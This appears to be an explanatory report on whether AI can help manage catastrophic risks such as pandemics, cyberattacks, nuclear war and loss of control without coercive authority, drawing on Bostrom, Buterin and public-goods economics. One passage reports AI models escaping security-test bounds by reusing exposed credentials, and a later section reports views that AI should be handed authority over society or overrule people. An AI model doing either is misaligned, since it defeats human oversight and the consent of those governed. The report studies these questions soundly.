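# Can powerful AI help manage global catastrophic risks without coercive authority?

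## What counts as managing risk without coercion

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a worldwide scale, such as the death of a large share of humanity. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds to some of these risks, but it may also help people manage them, for instance by finding flaws in software before attackers do, or by helping states check that their rivals keep an arms agreement. Coercive authority is a recognised power to make others comply by force or the threat of punishment. People disagree about whether very capable AI could prevent or contain catastrophes when neither the AI nor any body that uses it has that power. Some think consent is enough, since nearly everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe. Others doubt it, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has argued that some technologies could leave no safe alternative to very strong policing and global governance. Still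 others would rely on consent from day to day and keep force in reserve.

Four threats make the question concrete. An engineered pandemic is an outbreak of a pathogen that someone has built or altered and then released, deliberately or by accident. A mass cyberattack disables or corrupts many computer systems at once, including those that run hospitals and power grids. Nuclear war is the use of nuclear weapons between states, whether a leader orders it deliberately or in response to a false alarm. Loss of control over AI means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot stop or correct them. The International AI Safety Report places cyberattacks and biological risks under malicious use of AI, and possible loss of control under malfunctions, according to *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary by the International Institute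 for Sustainable Development. Nuclear war belongs with these threats because of its scale, and because states have decades of practice at limiting it by agreement.

### What AI can do in late 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. The newest encryption standards use different mathematics and do not have these flaws, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

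Four days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had told organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute has built, a test with no planted flaw.

The evidence on biology is more mixed. In 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and some with the internet alone, and found no significant difference in overall success. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed the transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The earlier result is therefore less reassuring now.

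As for control, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they show models getting outside the bounds of tests that some of the best-resourced developers in the world ran or commissioned. This evidence will soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

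### Threats, offers and the baseline

Kiener's entry *Coercion* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Threats are harder to classify than force. A guard who locks someone in a cell coerces them whatever they choose, but a threat works through the victim's own decision. Most of the philosophical argument since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" has been about threats.

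The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified form of Nozick's account. Person P coerces person Q when P aims to keep Q from doing something and credibly tells Q that P will impose a consequence that makes doing it less desirable than refraining. Q must then refrain, at least partly to make that consequence less likely. For example, a government coerces a laboratory director when it stops her from growing a banned virus by telling her it will close her laboratory if she does.

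A travel agent attaches a consequence to a choice by withholding the holiday from customers who do not pay, but nobody thinks this is coercion. Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by comparing the outcomes of agreeing and refusing with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". If the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. A robber makes a threat because a person who refuses gets hurt, and people who keep their wallets normally do not. The travel agent makes an offer because a person who refuses simply remains without a holiday. Proposals that combine a reward for agreeing with a penalty for refusing, which philosophers call "throffers", count as threats on this test because refusal still leaves the recipient below the baseline. A treaty that pays its members and punishes everyone else would be a throffer.

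"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. The same ambiguity can arise between states, for example if a government has broken into its neighbour's power grid every month for years and proposes to stop if the neighbour admits its inspectors. Nozick's answer was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The legal philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whose approach the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the standard starting point, always used a moral baseline. In his view, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, and it coerces only if they have no reasonable choice but to give in.

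If coercion must involve a wrong, as a moralised definition holds, then a fair court that fines a careless laboratory may not be coercing it, which makes the definition awkward for discussing institutions. Kiener notes that political philosophers often count a state's force and threats as coercion whatever their moral quality. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces, and may be right to. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) goes further in this direction and shifts attention from the pressure the victim feels to the coercer's power to enforce a decision. That sense suits this report better. Calling an arrangement coercive in this sense does not condemn it, so people who want an enforcement backstop (coercive measures held in reserve in case voluntary cooperation fails) can accept the label.

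Coercion can also exist without coercive authority. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each threatened nuclear retaliation to deter the other from striking first, but neither had any recognised power to give the other orders. So a world with no international police could still contain a great deal of coercion.

### Influence that is not coercion

An inducement is an offer that makes cooperation more attractive and leaves those who decline no worse off than before. For example, if a government offers free AI security checks to any hospital that shares data about the attacks it suffers, a hospital that declines keeps the security it already had.

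Persuasion works by giving reasons, and a warning is one kind of reason. If an AI tells a health ministry that an outbreak will reach the capital within days unless officials trace contacts, that is a warning rather than a threat, because the AI will not cause the outbreak. The two can be harder to distinguish when the speaker controls the outcome. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on Nozick, describes his case of an employer before a union vote. An employer who would rather close than deal with a union, and says so only to inform the workers, gives a warning. An employer who would prefer to stay open, but commits to closing to influence the vote, makes a threat. The case is disputed when the employer would close if the union won and truthfully says so, but does so because the news will change votes. An AI company that forecasts disaster for clients who leave its service could easily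 be in the same disputed position.

Manipulation is harder to define. Some philosophers define it as hidden influence, but that leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are obvious. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Irving tries to change Tonya's mind by making her doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his advice. He neither forces nor threatens her, but he doesn't give her a good reason either. An AI adviser could do something similar. If it taught a ministry to distrust its own epidemiologists, it would have power over the ministry without holding any coercive authority. *Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) classes manipulation as a form of power. Ethicists also commonly hold that manipulated consent is not valid, so an arrangement can be free of coercion without being consensual.

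Excluding people from a benefit means withholding it from those who do not meet its terms. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases of risky biology research by scientists using its Claude chatbot. The company blocked the chats, though no law required it to (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Losing a chatbot does not by itself stop anyone's research, but the scientists did lose something they had been using. Whether that puts them below the baseline depends on whether they had any claim to it.

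### Why trade bans are a borderline case

It is harder to tell whether exclusion is coercive when states do the excluding. Suppose a group of states agrees on safety rules for biology and refuses to sell laboratory equipment to any state that doesn't join. This could be seen as a threat or as only a refusal to deal. The best-known real example is the ozone treaty, which restricted trade with non-members.

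The ban is a threat when measured against what the outsider could expect last year, because the outsider used to buy equipment and now cannot. A second handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, so expectation alone would make the price rise a threat too, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. If states are free to choose whom they trade with, the ban looks like the merchant's price rise. If an earlier agreement gives the outsider a right to buy, the ban takes away something the outsider was owed, so it is a threat under the moral baseline.

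Two further considerations can bring a ban closer to coercion. David Zimmerman argued that even an offer coerces if the person making it also keeps the recipient from something better, as when an employer offers starvation wages on an island and prevents anyone from building a boat. By that test, members who also press every other supplier to refuse are closer to coercion than members who only decline to sell. Joan McGregor thought the imbalance of power mattered more than the cause of the recipient's situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that the stronger party coerces when it exploits the weaker party's dependence on it and its own influence over whether some serious harm occurs, such as loss of life or security. A ban on vaccines would fit that description much more readily than a ban on luxury goods.

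Whether a ban is coercive may also depend on how it relates to the rule it is meant to enforce. Kiener describes a view on which a permissible act becomes illegitimate when someone ties it unduly to a demand, as blackmailers do. Refusing to sell DNA-making machines to a state with no biosafety rules has an obvious safety reason of its own, unlike refusing to sell it wheat.

No single test settles all of these cases, but a ban on trade with a holdout (a person, firm or state that declines to take part in a shared protective arrangement) is fairly clearly not an inducement if it cuts off trade the holdout already had, because refusal then leaves the holdout worse off than before. Such a ban may be mild or justified, but it is still pressure, and a scheme that needs such pressure does not show that consent is enough.

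### Who would hold the authority

An AI system could itself hold coercive authority. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, mostly discusses tools that inform people or help them bargain, but it also raises the possibility of one day empowering very reliable AI systems to enforce parts of a treaty. An AI that could shut down a facility against the data centre owner's will would have such authority.

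Coercive authority could sit with an international body, which might use AI only to gather evidence and then impose penalties through human officials. It could also stay with national governments, which hold most of it now. In Thomas Hobbes's classic argument for such authority, whoever performs first under a contract has no assurance that the other side will follow unless some power exists to compel them. Courts and police supply that assurance within a country, but nobody reliably supplies it between countries.

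An arrangement can be voluntary between states and coercive inside them. A state might freely join an agreement on screening DNA orders, with the right to leave at any time, and then carry out the agreement by passing a law that fines companies for skipping the checks. People who claim that AI can manage risk without coercive authority usually mean that neither the AI nor the international body would have such authority. The more ambitious claim, that AI could also manage risk without national police and courts, needs separate evidence.

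### Four models and a common test

An advisory-only system forecasts, warns and recommends, but cannot act on its own advice. For example, an AI might alert health ministries to a suspicious cluster of infections and leave the response to them.

An opt-in protective service is a defence that covers only those who choose it. For example, one hospital might sign up for an AI that finds and repairs flaws in its software, while another chooses not to.

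Consent-based monitoring means checking for danger only where the monitored party has agreed to the monitoring and its terms. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA could let an AI screen its orders, report only the suspicious ones, and keep the rest private.

In the last model, AI helps states with verification, which means checking whether a party is following a rule it has accepted. Forethought suggests that AI systems could serve as arms inspectors that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which might let states sign agreements they all want but consider too risky.

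Each of these arrangements can be judged by whom it covers, what it detects, who acts on what it detects, and how fast they act. An arrangement can do well on three of these and still fail. For example, a perfect detector is little use if the only people able to respond are unavailable or never joined.

The cryptography announcement of December 2026 shows how these questions apply to a real case. The researchers found a flaw rather than an attack, and they cannot be sure who else has found it. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The two companies reported the flaw to the US government and support its call for a faster move to the newer encryption standards. They have brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish sooner. It is up to whoever runs each system to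 make the move, and only the systems that move are protected. Neither company can force an organisation to hurry, and one that delays leaves itself and whatever its customers send it exposed.

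## The argument that only coercive authority can prevent catastrophe

An organisation that delays changing its encryption mostly endangers itself and its customers. But some future technology might let one careless or malicious person endanger everybody, and then a defence that covers only those who join would not be enough. Bostrom (2019) gives the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks only luck has kept anyone from drawing a black one.

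Nick Bostrom illustrates this by imagining that nuclear weapons were easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, Szilard could have asked his colleagues to keep quiet, but he would have had to explain why, and each explanation would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. The authorities would then have had to use force, confiscating glass and batteries and raiding people's homes.

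Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global economic output of more than half, lasting over a decade. A death toll of 15 per cent would be more than double the share of the world's population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined.

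Three features define the default condition. States have too little capacity for preventive policing to make any crime virtually impossible, even one that nearly everyone abhors. The world has too little capacity for global governance to reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Finally, motives vary widely enough that many people and states act largely from self-interest, while a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

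### From four vulnerabilities to two remedies

If mass destruction becomes easy, the main problem is the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would cause it even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability. A pathogen could qualify without being very easy to make. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, only one such team anywhere would need to succeed to cause a global catastrophe.

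Ordinary leaders can also cause a catastrophe if their incentives are bad enough (Type-2a). If submarines became easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever nuclear power struck first might escape retaliation, and each would fear that the other was about to strike. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI might be a real example, since a developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone less careful.

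In other cases, millions of people each gain a little from an act that slightly harms everyone, and the harms add up to a catastrophe (Type-2b). His example is a version of global warming that raises temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees. The last category is hidden dangers (Type-0). In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. A similar mistake about a more dangerous experiment could kill everyone.

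Bostrom considers four ways to keep such vulnerabilities from ending in disaster: restricting technology, changing people's motives, strengthening preventive policing and strengthening global governance. A complete halt to invention would do so much harm that he counts it as a catastrophe itself. Changing motives would help only a little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. The reduction is small because nobody knows whether it would take one destructive person or thousands to ruin civilisation with a given technology. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six powers of ten, halving the number of such people shifts it by only 0.3 of a power, which is 5 to 10 per cent of the scale's length.

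That leaves policing and governance. Police would have to stop plotters before they act, since punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die. A global body would have to stop states from striking first, free-riding on others, and failing to police their own people. If one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, Bostrom writes, a state that refused to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community". He thinks the two capacities together would deal with most vulnerabilities. They would do less about hidden dangers, because even well-coordinated leaders would go ahead with a technology they did not know was dangerous.

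"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" by Nick Bostrom describes a hypothetical surveillance system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes suspicious footage to an officer, who can ask questions, send a drone or call the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, which is less than 1 per cent of world output. It might have to be built before a threat appears, because a dangerous discovery could leave only hours or days to respond, and construction would take years.

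Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He treats the chance that it is true as one reason to want stronger policing and governance, but does not judge whether that reason outweighs the others. His claim is therefore narrower than the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* suggests when it presents him as arguing for enlarged state powers. He also accepts that targeted measures would give partial protection. For example, if a few closely monitored companies made DNA to order, nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. His argument for coercive authority is about general protection against whatever dangerous technologies are invented, so consent could still be enough for some particular threats.

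### How strong the premises are

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" of people who want the world to end and can't be deterred. That would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Critics reply that an attacker also needs knowledge, materials and competence, and that such people may be poorly connected and bad at organising. Many terrorists want something more specific, such as territory or a change of government, so states can sometimes bargain with them.

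How reassuring this is depends on how many of the 8,000 could succeed. If one in ten thousand could, and they acted independently, the expected number of successes would be 0.8, and the chance of at least one would be about 55 per cent. The world could survive that if the weapon destroyed a single city, but not if it were a pathogen that killed billions. If one in a hundred could succeed, the expected number would be 80. These shares are only illustrative. AI matters to the argument because an AI that gives expert help to anyone who asks could raise the number of capable attackers a hundredfold without changing anybody's motives.

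No such attack has happened, which also suggests that mass destruction may be harder, the people who want it less capable, or existing safeguards better than people assume. But Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Past failures are also weaker evidence about attackers who have better help, such as AI models that no longer make the mistakes seen in Active Site's trial.

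Nobody has direct evidence that the urn holds a black ball. Nielsen (2023) opens his notes on the hypothesis with a 1978 passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan about some indirect evidence. Astronomers have found no sign of extraterrestrials, so some scientists suspect that advanced civilisations tend to destroy themselves. Sagan thought it premature to despair, and the sky would look just as empty if humans were among the first advanced civilisations.

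The hypothesis also assumes that technology keeps advancing. Bostrom rejects a general halt but favours "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For instance, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because cheaper enrichment would make bombs easier to build. The order of inventions matters because a vulnerability can close once people can afford a defence that keeps the damage tolerable. Bostrom doubts that a defence will always exist, and suggests there may be none against nuclear weapons. Those who would rather rely on defence are more hopeful that one can be found.

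### Defence instead of control

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone more power over them. In *d/acc* (2025) he calls this decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Air filters already slow the spread of any airborne virus, and pocket testers beep when they detect the new virus. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Together these measures end the outbreak within two months, so nobody has to compel the other 40 per cent.

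Buterin cites the freedom tag as an example of the centralised control he wants to avoid. He objects mainly that central authorities are often a source of risk themselves. He points out that governments funded the kind of virus research that may have caused the Covid pandemic. He also thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and safety laws usually exempt them.

His plan depends on defence beating attack in biology, computing and other fields, on enough people adopting it, and on having enough time. He found the objection about time most compelling. If superintelligent AI is only a few years away, the defences may arrive too late, and just slowing technology down is unstable because whoever cheats gets ahead. So he would first make people legally liable for the harm AI does, including people whose poorly secured equipment an AI hijacks. If that were too weak, he would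 fit industrial AI chips with a lock that shuts them down unless three international bodies all sign an approval every week. By withholding approval, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, since a laptop will probably be able to do within five years what only a supercomputer can do today. Both also rest on coercive authority, because courts enforce liability and the lock would switch off computers against their owners' wishes. Even a leading advocate of decentralised defence therefore keeps enforcement as a backstop in case time runs short.

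Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, starts from the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself often frightens its neighbours into arming too. He proposes that states use AI-driven industry to build defences in large quantities, and let their rivals verify that these systems are defensive. He also expects abundance to weaken the motive for conflict, as he argued in the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Suppose, for example, that two rivals each hold half the world's resources, that AI will soon multiply the total a hundredfold, and that each doubling is worth the same to either side. If they share peacefully, each ends up with 100 times what it has now, or between six and seven doublings. A side that took everything would have 200 times as much, which is only one more doubling. Few leaders would risk the gains from sharing by starting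 a war for that extra doubling.

Abundance helps less when rivals are fighting over status, religion or a particular piece of land, and it does not help at all with someone who wants destruction for its own sake. In Bostrom's first-strike scenario, leaders attack mainly because they fear being hit first, and being rich would not make them feel safe. Preventing such an attack would depend mostly on verifiable defence, but some defences are hard to separate from attack. Even a shield that only intercepts missiles could protect an aggressor from retaliation. Rivals would need to build such shields at a similar pace and keep checking each other's progress.

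Some people who worry about AI have proposed a "pivotal act", a drastic step by which the first developer of very powerful AI stops everyone else from building a dangerous system. A common example is destroying the world's advanced AI chips. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, argues that merely planning such an act does harm. Other companies and governments would have good reason to fear the planner and race against it, and colleagues inside the company would find it harder to trust one another. Critch also rejects the assumption that nobody outside the company could help, since developers can show governments and the public what AI can do and work with them on regulation. For this to succeed, public institutions must act before a reckless developer finishes building a dangerous system. Critch objects to a single company seizing coercive authority,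 but his argument leaves room for others to hold it.

### What could go wrong with the remedy

Bostrom concedes much of the case against stronger control. A despot with complete surveillance could stop a rebellion before it began. A world government run by fanatics could be permanent, because it would have no rivals and might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Under a tyranny today, people may at least be able to flee or to see that other countries do better. He adds that stronger control within states might make wars between them worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and spread propaganda effectively.

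People would also want to seize or misuse the monitoring system. If it blocked every other route to mass harm, a malicious person's best plan might be to get a job inside it or fool its AI. Officials could extend it from bioweapons to ordinary crime and then to peaceful protest, because the cameras would already be there. As a safeguard, Bostrom suggests structured transparency, which reveals an agreed fact about data and hides the rest. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. He adds, reasonably, that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in panic after an attack.

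The surveillance could also harm innocent people by mistake. Suppose the AI behind the tags monitored eight billion people, caught all 8,000 plotters among them and flagged only one innocent person in a thousand. It would still flag about eight million innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter. Officers could clear most of them, but the public might not want to risk releasing a real plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, many people would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Some critics fear that such intrusive policing would also radicalise people and enlarge the apocalyptic residual.

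Mistaken policies could be harder to notice than mistaken arrests. When governments respond to a pandemic in different ways, people can compare the results. Under a single authority, they would have nothing to compare. They might also hesitate to complain if they knew that the authority recorded every word. As an example of centralised judgement going wrong, Buterin cites the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

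If bombs were as easy to make as in Bostrom's story, most people would probably accept the dangers of coercive authority. The case for it is much weaker when people can still reduce a threat by restricting materials or building defences, because a permanent tyranny would itself be a catastrophe.

### Whether AI should hold the power

In Bostrom's illustration, AI watches and human officers decide what to do. Some people in the industry expect AI to make the decisions too. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 25 November 2026, described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical.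 They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show the cars are safer.

Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei also said there would be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's (2026) Newsweek report, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

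Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", and accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control without substantially changing what they build. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026) reported that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Axios stood by its reporting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

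Castro reports that Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction works well for drugs but less well for emergencies, where completing the task may also involve overruling people. An AI that contains an outbreak might have to close an airport, and one that stops a mass cyberattack might have to disconnect a company that objects.

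Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks much of the industry already expects AI to take control of governments and companies. In an October lecture at Harvard, he called this a "silent consensus" and said people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that a man who builds AI at a large laboratory told her that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he was much more afraid of everyone dying.

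The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the companies have anything better to offer. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he argues that the alternatives he has seen are either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligent AI. That option would have to bind every capable developer, including those who would rather continue, so it again raises the question of enforcement.

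Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the company wants it to guide development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A model that followed the code would have only as much authority as people let it keep, because they could always switch it off. The code would do less to stop a government from using an obedient model to enforce its own orders.

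## How many must take part for protection to work

In Buterin's imagined pandemic, the outbreak ends within two months even though 40 per cent of people ignore the warnings. In Bostrom's worst case, one small team anywhere in the world can kill billions. A voluntary arrangement will nearly always have some holdouts, so whether voluntary participation is enough depends a great deal on which case a threat resembles.

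Safety from a global catastrophe is what economists call a public good. Nobody can keep others from benefiting, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as examples. The usual problem with public goods is free riding, in which each party hopes to benefit while others provide the good, so too little of it is supplied.

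### Best shots, sums and weakest links

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other rules. Under the best-shot rule, the largest single contribution sets the amount, so one success is enough for everybody. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets it. The level of a weakest-link risk therefore depends on the least careful participant.

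Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, applies much the same division to states in his book *Why cooperate?*. One country with a good enough spacecraft could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Polio, on the other hand, can return from the last country that still has it. Each of the four threats in this report involves all three rules:

| Threat | Best shot | Sum of efforts | Weakest link |
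|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Designing a vaccine | Cutting transmission | Stopping every maker of a pathogen |
| Mass cyberattack | Finding a flaw and writing the repair | Installing the repair on many computers | Securing every supplier with access to a shared network |
| Nuclear war | Inventing a way to count warheads without revealing their design | Reducing the world's stock of warheads | Keeping every nuclear state from launching |
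| Loss of control over AI | Discovering how to train controllable models | Testing many models and sharing the failures | Keeping every capable developer from building an uncontrollable system |

Hirshleifer concluded that free riding should be mildest for weakest-link goods and worst for best-shot goods. Suppose ten states each hold a stock of a dangerous virus. Guarding a stock costs 1 unit, and each state gains 5 units if all ten stocks are safe. A state that expects the other nine to guard theirs will guard its own, because skimping would save 1 and lose 5. With a best-shot good such as a vaccine, each state can instead hope that another will pay for the research. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found this pattern in experiments.

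The prediction assumes that people want protection to work and trust each other to do their part. If each of ten states thinks every other is 95 per cent likely to guard its stock, the chance that all nine others do so is 63 per cent, and guarding is still worthwhile. With a hundred states, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent, and a self-interested state would not bother. Verification could restore some of that trust, but it would not change the mind of someone who wants a pandemic, whose cooperation matters most.

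### When partial coverage is enough

Epidemiologists write R0 for the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody has any protection. If a share c of people then gain full protection, each case infects only R0 × (1 − c) others. The outbreak shrinks once that number falls below one, which happens when c is greater than

1 − 1/R0.

At R0 = 3 the threshold is about 67 per cent, so a third of the population could decline and the outbreak would still die out. For a pathogen with an R0 of 15, roughly as contagious as measles, the threshold would be 93 per cent.

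Success depends on effective coverage, which is the share of people who take part multiplied by how well the protection works. At R0 = 3, a vaccine that blocks 80 per cent of transmission has to reach 83 per cent of people to stop an outbreak. A vaccine that blocks 60 per cent cannot stop it by itself, even if everyone takes it.

Buterin's scenario is plausible on these numbers, if a little optimistic. If his air filters halve R0 from 3 to 1.5, the threshold falls to 33 per cent. If 60 per cent of people then take precautions that cut transmission by 60 per cent, effective coverage is 36 per cent, which is just enough. With such a small margin, though, the outbreak would probably take much longer than two months to fade. The formula also assumes that people mix evenly. Holdouts often live near each other or send their children to the same schools, and a virus can keep spreading among them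 after the national average has passed the threshold.

### When one failure is enough

If N independent actors each have a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If 100 laboratories each have a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophic leak per year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent a year. With 1,000 equally careful laboratories, it is 63 per cent.

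A few careless laboratories can account for most of the danger. Suppose 95 laboratories each have a 0.01 per cent chance of a leak and five each have a 5 per cent chance. The chance of at least one leak is 23 per cent. Halving the risk at all 95 careful laboratories barely changes that figure, while halving it at the other five brings the figure down to 13 per cent. A voluntary safety scheme could sign up 95 per cent of laboratories and leave nearly all of the risk in place, since careless laboratories may well be the last to join.

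The formula also assumes that laboratories fail independently. If all 100 relied on the same AI to check their work, they would tend to fail together. Disasters might then be rarer, but a single blind spot in the AI could affect every laboratory at once.

### Accidents and attackers

The same coverage can protect well against accidents but very little against an attacker. Imagine a hundred equally large companies that sell synthetic DNA, 95 of which catch every dangerous order. Each year 200 customers order something dangerous by mistake, and each such order has a 1 per cent chance of starting an outbreak if a company fills it. Without any checks, the chance of at least one outbreak would be 87 per cent. Customers who make mistakes have no reason to avoid the companies that check, so those companies refuse about 190 of the 200 orders. The other ten leave about a 10 per cent chance of an outbreak.

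An attacker who knows which five companies do not check will order from one of them. An attacker who doesn't know can keep trying, and would need about 17 attempts on average if refusals had no consequences. The checks become much more useful if companies report refusals and the police stop the buyer after the first one, because an attacker who is guessing then has only one attempt, with a 5 per cent chance of success. But this relies on national police, so it supports only the more modest claim that no new international authority is needed.

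### Why treaties without an enforcer tend to be small or shallow

States could close the gap by agreeing that every supplier must check its orders. However, no state has to join a treaty, and a member can usually leave after giving notice. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that when many countries share a resource, treaties that rely only on their members' self-interest achieve little more than no cooperation would.

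Barrett's *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, gives an example with ten identical countries. Each chooses how much effort q to put into a shared good such as cleaner air. Each country's net gain is 10Q − q²/8, where Q is the total effort of all ten. Every unit of effort therefore benefits all the countries equally, but only the country that makes it bears the burden. Treaty members choose the effort that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself, which is always 40 units. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

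| Members | Effort per member | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

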